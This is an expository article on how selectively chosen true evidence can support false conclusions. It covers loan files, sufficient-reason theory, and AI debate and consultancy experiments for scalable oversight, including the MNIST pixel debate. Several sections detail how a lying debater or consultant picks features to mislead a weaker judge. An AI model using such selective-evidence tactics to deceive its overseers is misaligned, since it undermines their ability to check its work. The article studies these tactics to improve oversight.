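# Which False Conclusions Sparse Selected Evidence Can Support Best

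## A judge who sees only a few chosen features

Selective disclosure is persuasion with true facts that an interested party has picked from a larger set. A defence lawyer does this when choosing exhibits, and a newspaper does so when choosing which events to report. Economists have studied it for decades. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) traces its version of the theory to a 1981 paper by the economist Paul Milgrom, in which a sender may withhold evidence but cannot invent any. Computer scientists later arrived at much the same structure when they began to ask how a person could check a more knowledgeable machine's work. In both fields the facts are true, and any harm comes from the choice among them. That choice matters most when the audience can consider only a few facts. It is then easy to support some false conclusions and nearly impossible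 to support others.

### A loan file with thirty entries

Suppose a bank's loan officer must decide whether an applicant will repay a loan. The applicant's file has thirty entries, such as salary payments, rent receipts and card balances, but the officer has time to look at only three. Each entry is a *feature*, a checkable part of the case. The officer is the *judge*, who decides from the revealed features only. In many experiments the judge is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. The *budget* is the largest number of features the judge may see, here three. The *selector* is whoever chooses which three entries to open, and the *mask* is that choice, which leaves the other twenty-seven shut.

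Limits this tight also occur in practice. US rules require a lender who refuses credit to disclose the principal reasons, which the lender selects. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

Suppose this applicant is a bad risk. Three of the thirty entries in the file are excellent and the rest are ordinary. A broker who earns a commission on every loan shows the officer only the three excellent ones. They are genuine, and the officer could confirm them with the employer, but they give a badly wrong picture of the file. Forensic laboratories face the same danger. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, points out that a laboratory which receives only some of the traces collected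 may be working from a biased sample, and that its opinion may therefore mislead.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give a reason to assume that the broker cannot forge an entry. The reason holds wherever the selector has an opponent. Their judge can test one feature herself, so if a selector misstates a feature, the opponent points to it, and the judge tests it and penalises the lie. Because lying is a losing move, their model leaves out false statements about features. A selector without an opponent has less to fear, and in that case the ban on forgery is just a rule of the setting.

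### Random draw, consultancy and debate

A *random draw* can decide which features the judge sees, so that nobody's interests affect the selection. There are 4,060 ways to open three entries out of thirty, and only one of them shows all three excellent entries. In 72 per cent of draws the officer sees none of them. A random draw can still mislead the officer, but only by chance, and the officer can calculate how often to expect that.

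The broker's arrangement is a *consultancy*, in which a single selector chooses all the evidence for one answer. The term comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which judges answered reading-comprehension questions about a story they could not read. A consultant who had read the story argued for one of two answers, using free text and short verbatim quotations. Consultants were assigned their answers at random, so half of them argued for the truth. Honest and dishonest consultants both present genuine quotations, which makes it hard for the judge to tell them apart.

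In a *debate*, two opposed selectors share the budget. The *honest debater* argues for the true answer and the *liar* for a false one, and both may show only true features. Many versions add *precommitment*, which requires each debater to name an answer before either shows a feature. Without it, a liar can switch to whichever wrong answer the judge finds attractive. Michael and colleagues compared debates with consultancies, giving a lone consultant twice as much space per turn as each debater to keep the total equal. Their judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

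Hearing both sides is not enough to correct for selective evidence. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) describe two advocates who hold large pools of observations from the same population, in which a fifth of the values are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true mean is 5. The advocate who wants a high estimate shows only 9s, and the one who wants a low estimate shows only 4s. If they show equal numbers, a reader who averages them gets 6.5, because the rare value appears as often as the common one. Cao and Sun correct this by allotting both sides the same total exposure, dividing it evenly among all the observations each side holds, and leaving an observation's share empty if the advocate withholds it. The 9s then fill a fifth of one side's space and the 4s fill four fifths of the other's, which brings the average back to 5.

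AI researchers study these arrangements because of scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. A person may be unable to read everything the system has read or follow all of its reasoning, and may miss subtle flaws in its answer without help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two systems argue before the person, each with an incentive to expose the other's errors. Few systems at the time were better than people at tasks suitable for a test, so they gave the debaters more information instead, showing them a whole image and the judge only a few of its pixels. Extra information is a rough substitute for greater ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats an earlier caution that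 the gap between people and superhuman systems will probably extend to logical reasoning and creativity, which hidden information does not imitate. Debate also does not help every judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports gains over consultancy on code and logic tasks only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. A judge who sees only a few features therefore models one part of the oversight problem, in which she fully understands each item but cannot see enough of them.

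### What one entry is worth

The *likelihood ratio* measures how far an entry should move the officer. It is the probability of seeing that entry if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the other answer is true. An applicant is "sound" if they will repay and "unsound" if they will not. Suppose that 45 per cent of the entries in a sound applicant's file are excellent, against 10 per cent in an unsound applicant's. (Farina and colleagues used these proportions for the best kind of ball in an experiment with two urns.) An excellent entry then has a likelihood ratio of 45/10, or 4.5, in favour of "sound". An ordinary entry has a ratio of 55/90, about 0.61, so it counts mildly against "sound".

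Ratios multiply, provided that the entries are independent of each other once the applicant's type is fixed:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio of entry 1 × ratio of entry 2 × …

Logarithms turn products into sums, which most people find easier. The *log-odds* of an answer are the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. They are zero at even odds, positive when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and negative when it is more likely wrong. Each excellent entry adds 1.50 to the log-odds of "sound" and each ordinary one subtracts 0.49. Starting from even odds, the possible masks of three entries and the complete file give the following results.

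| What the judge sees | Log-odds of "sound" | Odds | Share of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 excellent | +4.51 | 91 to 1 for | 0.02% |
| 2 excellent, 1 ordinary | +2.52 | 12 to 1 for | 2% |
| 1 excellent, 2 ordinary | +0.52 | 1.7 to 1 for | 26% |
| 3 ordinary | −1.48 | 4.4 to 1 against | 72% |
| all 30 entries | −8.78 | about 6,500 to 1 against | – |

So the broker makes odds of 6,500 to one against the applicant look like 91 to one in favour, using only true entries.

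A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one proposition over another, but how probable each proposition is also depends on the starting odds. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to explain in their reports that observations may be much more probable under one proposition than under another without the first proposition being more likely to be true. If only one applicant in 200 were sound, a ratio of 91 would raise the officer's probability that an applicant is sound to only about 31 per cent.

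### Three officers at the same desk

The table assumes a particular way of reading evidence, and different officers would read the broker's three entries differently.

One officer asks only whether the evidence is *consistent* with the answer. Both sound and unsound applicants can have excellent entries in their files, so the broker's three rule out neither answer. This officer rejects an answer only if an entry contradicts it, no matter how strongly the evidence weighs against it. If no sound applicant can have a current bankruptcy order under the bank's rules, that single entry proves the applicant unsound. A liar who faces such a judge has to avoid revealing any feature that is inconsistent with the false answer, and the honest debater has to find one.

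A second officer treats the three entries as a *random draw*. She multiplies the ratios, gets 91 to one and puts the probability that the applicant is sound at 99 per cent. Her arithmetic is correct, but she does not account for the fact that somebody picked the entries. Kovařík and Carey include this kind of judge in their model. She knows how common each kind of world is and updates correctly on the values of the revealed features, but infers nothing from which features were revealed. The judge in the digit debate of Irving and colleagues is of the same kind, because they trained it on randomly selected pixels.

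The third officer *allows for selection*. She knows that the file has thirty entries and that the broker argues for "sound" whatever the truth, so she asks how often such a broker could find three excellent entries to show. He almost always could if the applicant were sound. He could do so 59 per cent of the time if the applicant were unsound, because thirty entries at 10 per cent each yield three excellent ones on average. The likelihood ratio of the whole display is therefore 1/0.59, or 1.7, and her probability rises from 50 to 63 per cent instead of 99. If the file had contained only three entries, the broker could not have selected among them and the full 91 would stand. A judge therefore needs to know both the size of the file and what the selector wants to make the correction properly.

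People fall somewhere between the second officer and the third. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, a sender saw some balls from a red or a yellow urn and could show one or more of them to a receiver, who then guessed how likely it was that the urn was red. When the sender had a single ball and showed one of the best kind, receivers guessed 0.82 on average, as a ratio of 4.5 implies. When the sender had fifty balls and could show one, receivers who saw the same kind of ball guessed 0.64 on average, so they had noticed the selection but had not discounted enough for it. A sender with fifty balls from the yellow urn will hold at least one of the best kind more than 99 per cent of the time, so if senders had always shown their best ball, the right guess would have been about one half. Some senders held good balls back when the urn was yellow, so seeing one was still some evidence for red,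 but even allowing for this, the guesses in this condition were about ten percentage points too high. The average probably combines two sorts of people. Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that some subjects corrected fully for selection, while many stated exactly the beliefs of someone who ignores whatever is not shown.

How much an opposing party helps depends on how sophisticated the decision-maker is. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that a strategically sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing parties, while competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated one. Yet Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, constructed an idealised lawsuit in which an unsophisticated and prejudiced jury still reaches the verdict that full information would support, as long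 as both litigants choose to produce evidence. Whether competition is enough for an unsophisticated decision-maker must therefore depend partly on the details of the evidence.

### Which lies, and when they win

For a given true case, budget and judge, an answer's *support* is the highest probability the judge gives it under any allowed mask. Which false answers have the highest support? And when does the judge end up giving one of them a higher probability than the true answer, after the honest side has had whatever share of the budget it is allowed?

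In the loan file, the false answer has higher support than the true one, even though the full file is overwhelmingly against it. If the officer assumes that the entries were drawn at random, "sound" has a support of 99 per cent, while an honest consultant can raise "unsound" to at most 81 per cent, by opening three ordinary entries. This happens because the evidence against the applicant is spread thinly over twenty-seven entries, while the case for him rests on three. Even in a debate where the honest debater opens two entries and the liar only one, the officer still favours "sound" by 1.7 to one, because one excellent entry outweighs three ordinary ones. The honest debater would win with two openings if the file also held a few very bad entries, each counting as strongly against the applicant as an excellent one counts for him.

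Irving and his colleagues had hoped for the opposite pattern. The plain-language summary of their proposal, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), rests on the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than a lie. That may well hold for most images, but it fails for this loan file. It also doesn't help predict which lies are easier to support than others. The loan officer has only one possible wrong answer, but a judge of handwritten digits has nine, and the liars in the digit debate had much more success with some of the nine than with others.

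## When a few features are enough for a conclusion

A current bankruptcy order proves the loan applicant unsound, whatever the other twenty-nine entries contain. The broker's three excellent entries make "sound" likely only if the officer assumes something about the twenty-seven entries she has not opened. Researchers who study explanations of classifiers have defined both situations exactly. They usually look for the features that account for an answer a classifier has already given. A liar needs the same kind of set of features for a false answer, so much of their theory applies to him too.

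### Assumptions about the hidden features

Let x be a case with d features, and let M be the rule that assigns an answer to every complete case. A mask S reveals some of x's features. The *completions* of S are all the complete cases that match x on the revealed features, with any combination of values for the hidden ones.

A *sufficient reason* is a set S such that M gives every completion the same answer it gives x. The bankruptcy order is a sufficient reason of size one. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) note in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* that theoretical computer scientists call these sets certificates.

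A *probabilistic sufficient reason* is a set of features for which M gives the original answer on at least a share δ of the completions, instead of on all of them. Equivalently, if a fair coin flip sets each hidden yes-or-no feature, M gives the original answer with probability at least δ. When δ is 1, this is the strict definition. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied such sets as "δ-relevant sets" in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*.

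A *sufficient input subset* is tested on a single artificial input rather than a range of completions. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, create this input by replacing each hidden feature with its average over the data. S qualifies if the classifier's score for the answer still reaches a set threshold τ on this input and no smaller part of S reaches it.

The choice among these tests matters a good deal in practice. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, ran Carter and colleagues' procedure on a classifier of handwritten digits and tested the resulting subsets. The classifier kept its answer for 91 per cent of the images when the hidden pixels took random values, but for only 46 per cent when they were all black. An adversary who could move each hidden pixel only a little from its true value changed the answer for just 2 per cent. This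 last test was mild, because the classifier still had a nearly complete picture.

### The best case for an answer

These definitions fix a standard of proof and look for a set that meets it. Support fixes the budget instead. For a true case x, an answer b and a budget of k features,

support of b = the maximum, over all masks S of at most k features, of P(judge answers b | the values of x on S)

If the judge fills in hidden features by coin flips, the true answer has a support of at least δ exactly when the case has a probabilistic sufficient reason with k features or fewer. Wäldchen and colleagues call the question of whether such a reason exists "Relevant-Input". *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) treats the trade-off between the number of features and the support as a data compression problem, in which S is a short description of the case and the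 distortion is the error from randomising the rest. The calculation for a liar is the same, with a false answer in place of the true one.

The words "at most" are there because an extra true feature can weaken an argument. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features. The rule outputs 1 unless exactly two of the features are 1, and the true case is 1, 1, 1. A judge who sees no features gives the true answer a probability of 5/8, since five of the eight possible cases have it. If she sees one or two features, the probability falls to 1/2, and it reaches 1 only when she sees all three. An honest selector who can show at most two features therefore does best by showing none.

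### Why a true case cannot prove a false answer

Suppose the true answer for x is a. A liar who shows only true features of x cannot find a sufficient reason for any other answer b, however large the budget. If S were such a reason, M would give b on every completion of S. Since S contains only features of x, x is itself a completion of S, so M would give b on x, which contradicts the assumption that the answer is a.

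*A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) relies on the closely related fact that any certificate for one answer must share a feature with any certificate for the opposite answer. The two must also give different values for at least one shared feature, since otherwise a single case could match both certificates and have both answers. A true file has only one value for each feature, so it cannot supply both certificates.

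The proof also limits how much support a false answer can have. If features are yes-or-no and k of the d features are revealed, there are 2^(d−k) possible completions, and the liar's answer is false in at least one of them, the true case. If each hidden feature is an independent fair coin flip, his answer can therefore have a probability of at most 1 − 1/2^(d−k). This limit is strict when only one or two features are hidden, but with three of thirty revealed, his answer can come within about one part in 134 million of certainty.

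A liar can therefore succeed only if the judge accepts less than certainty, evaluates an artificial input instead of the real completions, or would get the answer wrong even after seeing the complete case.

### Five votes

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority and votes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the true answer is 1. The judge knows the majority rule and treats each hidden vote as a fair coin flip. A single selector argues to the judge for either 1 or 0.

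With a budget of two, an honest selector shows two 1s. The majority is then 1 unless all three hidden votes are 0, which has a probability of 1/8, so the true answer has a probability of 7/8. A liar shows the two 0s, which gives the false answer the same probability.

With a budget of three, the honest selector shows all three 1s, which form a sufficient reason, so the true answer is certain. The liar has only two 0s to show. Opening any other vote would reveal a 1 and lower the probability of his answer from 7/8 to 3/4, so he leaves the rest of his budget unused.

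| Budget | Support of the true answer | Support of the false answer | False answer if the liar must use the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 |
| 2 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 7/8 | 0 |

The liar's 7/8 is the most anyone could get from two features out of five. Of the eight ways to fill in the three hidden votes, only the true case, 1, 1, 1, defeats him. The last column also suggests a simple safeguard. If the judge requires the whole budget to be used, the liar can't stop while he is ahead, although this would also hurt the honest selector in Arenas and colleagues' example.

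All of these figures are calculated as if nobody had chosen which votes to show. If the five votes are coin flips, a selector who always argues for 0 can show two 0s in 26 of the 32 possible cases, and 0 is the true answer in 16 of those. A judge who allows for selection would therefore give 0 a probability of 62 per cent, well below 7/8. Three 1s prove that the answer is 1 no matter who picked them or why, so they need no correction.

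Stand-in values help the liar more than coin flips do. Suppose the judge replaces each hidden vote with its average, one half, and answers 1 if the total exceeds 2.5. Revealing a single 0 brings the total to 2, so one feature is enough to make her answer 0 with no sign of doubt, even if the true answer is 1. The proof doesn't protect her, because she tests an input with four half-votes, which is not a possible case.

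### Finding a sufficient input subset

Carter and colleagues designed their method to work for any classifier, including one whose inner workings are hidden. It needs only the classifier's score for the answer in question, the threshold and the stand-in values.

1. Begin with the complete case. Try masking each feature in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the score highest.
2. Do the same with the features that remain, and carry on until every feature is masked. Record the order in which they went.
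3. Rebuild from the fully masked input by restoring features in reverse order, so that the last feature masked is the first to return. Stop as soon as the score reaches the threshold. The restored features are the subset.
4. Mask that subset in the original case and repeat the search on the other features, until what is left no longer reaches the threshold.

A 28-by-28-pixel digit image has 784 features, so the first pass through steps 1 and 2 takes about 308,000 classifier evaluations.

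Carter and colleagues' search masks the whole input instead of stopping when the score first drops below the threshold, because the score can recover. In one example, they set the threshold at 0.7 for a network that read 99.1 per cent of test digits correctly. As the search masked the pixels of a 9, the network's probability for "9" fell below 0.7, but it later recovered as more pixels were masked. Stopping at the first drop would have returned a subset that scores 0.700. The complete search returned a smaller subset that scores 0.704 and that a person can recognise more easily as part of a 9.

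Removing any single pixel from the final subset takes the score below the threshold. The image may still contain a smaller sufficient subset, because the procedure follows only one path through an enormous number of masks. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, notes that a case may contain several minimal sufficient subsets and that step 4 finds only those that do not overlap. In the committee, any two of the three 1s bring the true answer to 7/8, but the three possible pairs all overlap, so the procedure would report only one.

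Whether a subset is sufficient depends on the judge. Carter and colleagues trained a second network, with a different design but similar accuracy, on the same digits. They found that a subset sufficient for one network was usually insufficient for the other. The first network relied on short continuous strokes, while the second relied on pixels scattered over the whole digit. So a selector has to know something about the judge to predict which pixels will persuade it.

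The published procedure starts from the classifier's answer for the complete image. Steps 1 to 3 would also run on the score of a false answer, but that score might never reach the threshold. Lying is easier if the judge is already mistaken. The network classified some of the test 5s as 6 or 0 even with every pixel visible, and the procedure found sufficient subsets of genuine pixels for those answers. Even a strict sufficient reason would not prevent this, because it guarantees only that the hidden pixels cannot change the judge's wrong answer.

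### One feature or 251

People usually want short explanations, but these tend to meet only a relaxed standard. Subercaseaux and colleagues show how much difference the standard can make with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Their model has 1,000 yes-or-no features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1. In the true case every feature is 1, so the answer is 1.

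A strict sufficient reason must contain at least 251 features, the first one and 250 of the others. If a probability of 0.999999 is good enough, the first feature alone is sufficient. When coin flips set the 999 hidden features, about half of them equal 1, and only 250 need to. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on coin flips, the chance that fewer than 250 equal 1 is below 1 in 10^54.

In another case, the first feature is again 1, but only 200 of the others are. The total is 1,200, so the true answer is 0. A liar shows the judge the first feature. The judge sees exactly what the honest selector showed her in the earlier case, so she is just as sure of the same answer, which is now false.

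Such a case would practically never happen if the features were independent coin flips, as the figure of 0.999999 assumes. But real features tend to move together. Whatever keeps one of the small features at 0 may well keep hundreds of others at 0, and then the false case could be quite common.

Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, for some linear models, even a tiny increase in δ can multiply the size of the smallest reason by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features. In one of their examples, a customer wants to know why a bank refused her a loan. She would hardly care whether the explanation holds for 95 per cent of similar applicants or for 94.9997 per cent, but she might care a lot about how long it is.

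Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller for the view that an explanation with more than nine features is probably too long for people. A judge who can take in only nine features cannot check a proof that needs 251, so she has to accept a high probability instead of a proof. When the proof is too long for her to check, she loses the protection against liars that strict proof offers.

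### How hard it is to find the best evidence

Both kinds of selector have to search for their evidence, and how hard that is depends on how the judge combines features. The search is easy if she adds them up. Subercaseaux and colleagues give each feature of a linear model a score, which is positive if the feature's value helps the model's answer and negative if it hurts. The size of the score grows with the feature's weight. They prove that the best mask of any size consists of the features with the highest scores, at least when the remaining features are set by coin flips. A liar only has to pick the features with the lowest scores instead.

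In one of their examples, the five features have scores of 5, 3, 2, −1 and −1. The true answer has a probability of 1/4 before the judge sees any features. The two features with the highest scores raise it to 7/8. The two with negative scores lower it to 1/8, which leaves 7/8 for the false answer. The loan officer who adds up log-odds is a judge of this kind, and the broker only has to pick the three best entries. Neural additive models, which process each feature separately and then add up the results, have the same advantage. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that finding the smallest provably sufficient set of features for such a network takes a number of queries that grows only in proportion to the number of features.

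Once features interact, the search becomes much harder. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the outcome determines which feature it tests next. For a tree, it is still easy to find a strict sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, by starting with all the features and dropping them one by one as long as the rest remain sufficient. This set may be larger than necessary. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives an example with two sets of different sizes, neither of which can lose a feature. Finding the smallest strict reason is NP-hard even for trees, so no method is fast on every tree unless P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe.

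With a probabilistic standard, dropping features one by one no longer works. In the example where the answer is 1 unless exactly two of three features are 1, the full set and the empty set both meet a standard of 5/8, but every set in between fails. A search that removes one feature at a time therefore stops at the full set, even though all three features could be removed. Arenas and colleagues proved that no other fast method works for trees in general unless P = NP.

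Neural networks are harder still. Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having too many masks to try and too many completions to count for each one. The counting is manageable in practice, since about 26,500 random completions are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence. Choosing the mask remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can come reasonably close to the size of the smallest set. Bassan and colleagues extended this result to networks with continuous inputs and to stand-in values, which remove the need for counting.

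Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, considers a decision tree whose answer is 0 in the true case, where every feature is 1. A selector may reveal as many of these 1s as he likes to make the false answer, 1, as probable as possible. Kozachinskiy proves that no fast algorithm can distinguish trees where some selection makes the false answer almost certain from trees where every selection leaves it almost impossible.

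The proof uses trees that depend on many overlapping groups of features. A group contributes most to the false answer, a probability of 3/4, when the selector hides exactly one of its members and one extra feature. Any other pattern gives at most 5/8. Because the groups overlap, the best choice for one can lower another's contribution, and choosing which features to hide is as hard as any problem in the class NP.

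Kozachinskiy has to assume that SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, has no quasi-polynomial algorithm. Such an algorithm would take time 2 to the power of some fixed power of log n, where n measures the size of the problem. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 did not disprove it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent of the new algorithm's running time for a standard form of SAT as roughly n·log log n/√(log n), which is only a little below n and far above any fixed power of log n.

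These theorems concern the worst case, and a small budget makes the problem easier for both sides. A broker can try all 4,060 sets of three entries in the loan file. Choosing six pixels from a digit image allows about 316 trillion masks, so a selector there needs a shortcut like the one Carter and colleagues use. Better shortcuts keep appearing. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) finds provably sufficient sets for medium-sized and large networks and can also put an upper limit on how far a set is from a minimal one. Hardness therefore gives a judge little reason to feel safe, since a liar needs only a good enough mask, not the best possible one.

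### Networks that select their own evidence

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a small sufficient set along with its answer, a method they call sufficient subset training. The network first processes the full input and produces an answer and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. The network then processes the input again with all other features masked.

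Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. The second, the faithfulness loss, grows when the masked input leads to a different answer from the complete input. The third is the sum of the feature scores, which keeps the subset small. Without this third loss, the network could select every feature and be perfectly faithful.

On images, Bassan and colleagues mostly used the mild adversarial test, in which hidden pixels stay close to their true values. They compared their networks with ordinary networks to which they applied Carter and colleagues' procedure.

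| Images | Procedure of Carter and colleagues: pixels shown | Answer holds | Sufficient subset training: pixels shown | Answer holds | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.35% | 98.1% | 1.42% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.87% | 84.6% | 12.99% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 0.15% | 77.3% | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

The trained networks were more faithful in all three rows, though on photographs they selected more pixels and lost some accuracy. The clearest gain was in speed. A trained network selected its subset in a fraction of a millisecond, while the step-by-step procedure took over four seconds for a digit and more than four minutes for an ImageNet photograph. Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, or more with the adversarial test.

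The size of the subset again depended on what replaced the hidden features. When random values filled the hidden pixels of a digit, the trained network needed 0.65 per cent of the image, about five pixels, and gave the same answer 99.1 per cent of the time. When the hidden pixels were black, it needed about 186 pixels. The order was reversed for film reviews, where the network needed 29 per cent of the text when a neutral mask symbol replaced the other words and 50 per cent when random words did, probably because random words can carry a sentiment of their own.

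Five pixels are very few for telling ten digits apart, and the training method may partly explain why they are enough. The selector and the judge are one network and learn together. The three losses don't prevent the network from encoding its answer in the positions of the pixels it chooses, in which case their values would hardly matter. A judge that had not trained with that selector might learn little from the same five pixels. The faithfulness loss also compares the masked answer with the network's first answer, even if the first answer was wrong. If the network reads a 5 as a 6, this loss favours a few real pixels that support the 6.

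## False answers whose features include those of the true answer

In the digit debate run by Irving and colleagues, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters show the judge where the image had ink but never where it was blank. Most of the strokes in a 5 could also belong to an 8, so a debater limited to ink has little evidence against "8".

### The rules of the digit debate

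Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on a black background. They first trained a small image classifier as the judge. It learned to name the digit in each training image from a few randomly chosen inked (non-black) pixels. Its input had two layers, one marking which pixels were revealed and the other giving their brightness. It named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels and 48.2 per cent from four.

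They then froze the judge. Training it together with the debaters would have required the true labels during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them. Each game had three steps.

1. Both debaters see the whole image. The honest debater names the true digit and the liar names a wrong one.
2. They take turns to reveal one inked pixel each, until the judge has four or six.
3. The judge scores all ten digits, and the debater whose digit has the higher score wins. The other eight scores don't count.

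The debaters needed no training. A program chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations of a game, mostly the promising ones. For each move, it sampled 10,000 continuations and ran the judge on the final pixels of each. Both sides could therefore test in advance how the judge would react to a set of pixels, which no debater could do with a human judge.

For every test image the program played nine games, one for each possible lie, and the image counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won. Because the search is partly random, taking the best of nine results would have overstated the liar's success rate. Irving and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater's success rate would have been 87.7 per cent instead of 88.9 with six pixels, and 83.8 instead of 85.2 with four.

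| Pixels | First to move | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar can change the lie | Honest debater wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average of both | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average of both | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

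With the lie fixed in advance, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four pixels and from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six, even though a liar chose half of the pixels. In their plain-language summary, Irving and colleagues describe the six-pixel result as the liar winning 11.1 per cent of the games, but that figure is the share of images for which at least one of the nine possible lies worked. A liar assigned a wrong digit at random would have won less often.

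### Why the liar gains by changing the lie

In the games without precommitment, the judge chose the highest of its ten scores, and any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. The honest debater's success rate fell by 25 percentage points with four pixels and by 14 with six.

A digital clock builds each digit from seven segments: top, middle, bottom, and an upper and a lower one on each side. A 5 lights all of them except the upper right and the lower left. Suppose the true digit is 5 and each debater may reveal one lit segment, with the honest debater going first. If the liar has committed to "3", the honest debater reveals the upper left segment, which a 3 leaves dark. If the liar has committed to "4", the honest debater reveals the top or bottom segment, which a 4 leaves dark. But no lit segment of a 5 rules out both 3 and 4. A liar who has not yet named an answer can wait for the first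 segment, add the lower right one, and claim whichever digit still fits. The judge then has two segments that fit the lie at least as well as the truth.

Precommitment therefore makes the honest debater's job easier. He needs only a small set of pixels that beats the wrong digit the liar has named, and he can use a different set in each of the nine games. Without precommitment, he would need one small set that beats all nine wrong digits. Irving and colleagues give much the same explanation, that naming the claim in advance reduces the arguments a debate has to cover.

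Precommitment also makes the order of play less important. Moving second can't be a disadvantage in this game, because the second player could copy any winning strategy of the first by ignoring the move just made. With four pixels, the honest debater did 17 points better moving second without precommitment, but only 3 points better with it. Much of the advantage of moving last probably came from letting a liar choose a lie after seeing nearly all the evidence.

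### The lies that worked

Irving and colleagues published two confusion matrices for the six-pixel judge, tables that count how often the judge gave each wrong answer for each true digit. When the pixels were random, the errors had no obvious pattern. In debates with precommitment, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 and a 4 as a 9.

The judge's errors on random pixels didn't cluster in the same places, as they should have if 5s and 8s simply looked alike to it, so the pattern must have something to do with how the debaters chose pixels. The paper calls it "likely an artifact" of the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could have refuted "8" by showing black where an 8 would be white. The summary says only that the rule may be the cause.

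Irving and colleagues did not test this explanation, as they report no games in which debaters could show black pixels. Later work has not filled the gap. The 2026 repetition with image cells, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, gives accuracies for whole datasets but not for individual classes. The direct evidence on which digits make good lies therefore comes from one judge and one set of images. But the explanation can be checked on the clock display, where every digit has a fixed shape.

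### A display that shows only lit segments

For each true digit, the table lists the false digits that no selection of lit segments can rule out, because each one lights all of the true digit's segments and at least one more. The table uses the common forms of 6 and 9, which have both a top and a bottom bar.

| True digit | Lit segments | Lies that lit segments cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all but the middle | 8 |
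| 1 | upper right, lower right | 0, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | all but upper left and lower right | 8 |
| 3 | all but upper left and lower left | 8, 9 |
| 4 | upper left, upper right, middle, lower right | 8, 9 |
| 5 | all but upper right and lower left | 6, 8, 9 |
| 6 | all but upper right | 8 |
| 7 | top, upper right, lower right | 0, 3, 8, 9 |
| 8 | all seven | none |
| 9 | all but lower left | 8 |

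The table contains 21 irrefutable lies. The liar claims "8" in nine of them and "9" in another five, which together make up two thirds of the total. Successful lies in the experiment were concentrated on the same two digits, and the table includes both of the easiest lies, 5 as 8 and 4 as 9. This is good support for the explanation, although a clock display is only a rough guide to handwriting. On the display, for example, nobody could refute "6" when the digit is 5. One of the sample games in the summary by Irving and colleagues has this pairing, and the honest debater wins it. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 5 and a 6 share. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where a handwritten 5 has ink and most 6s have none.

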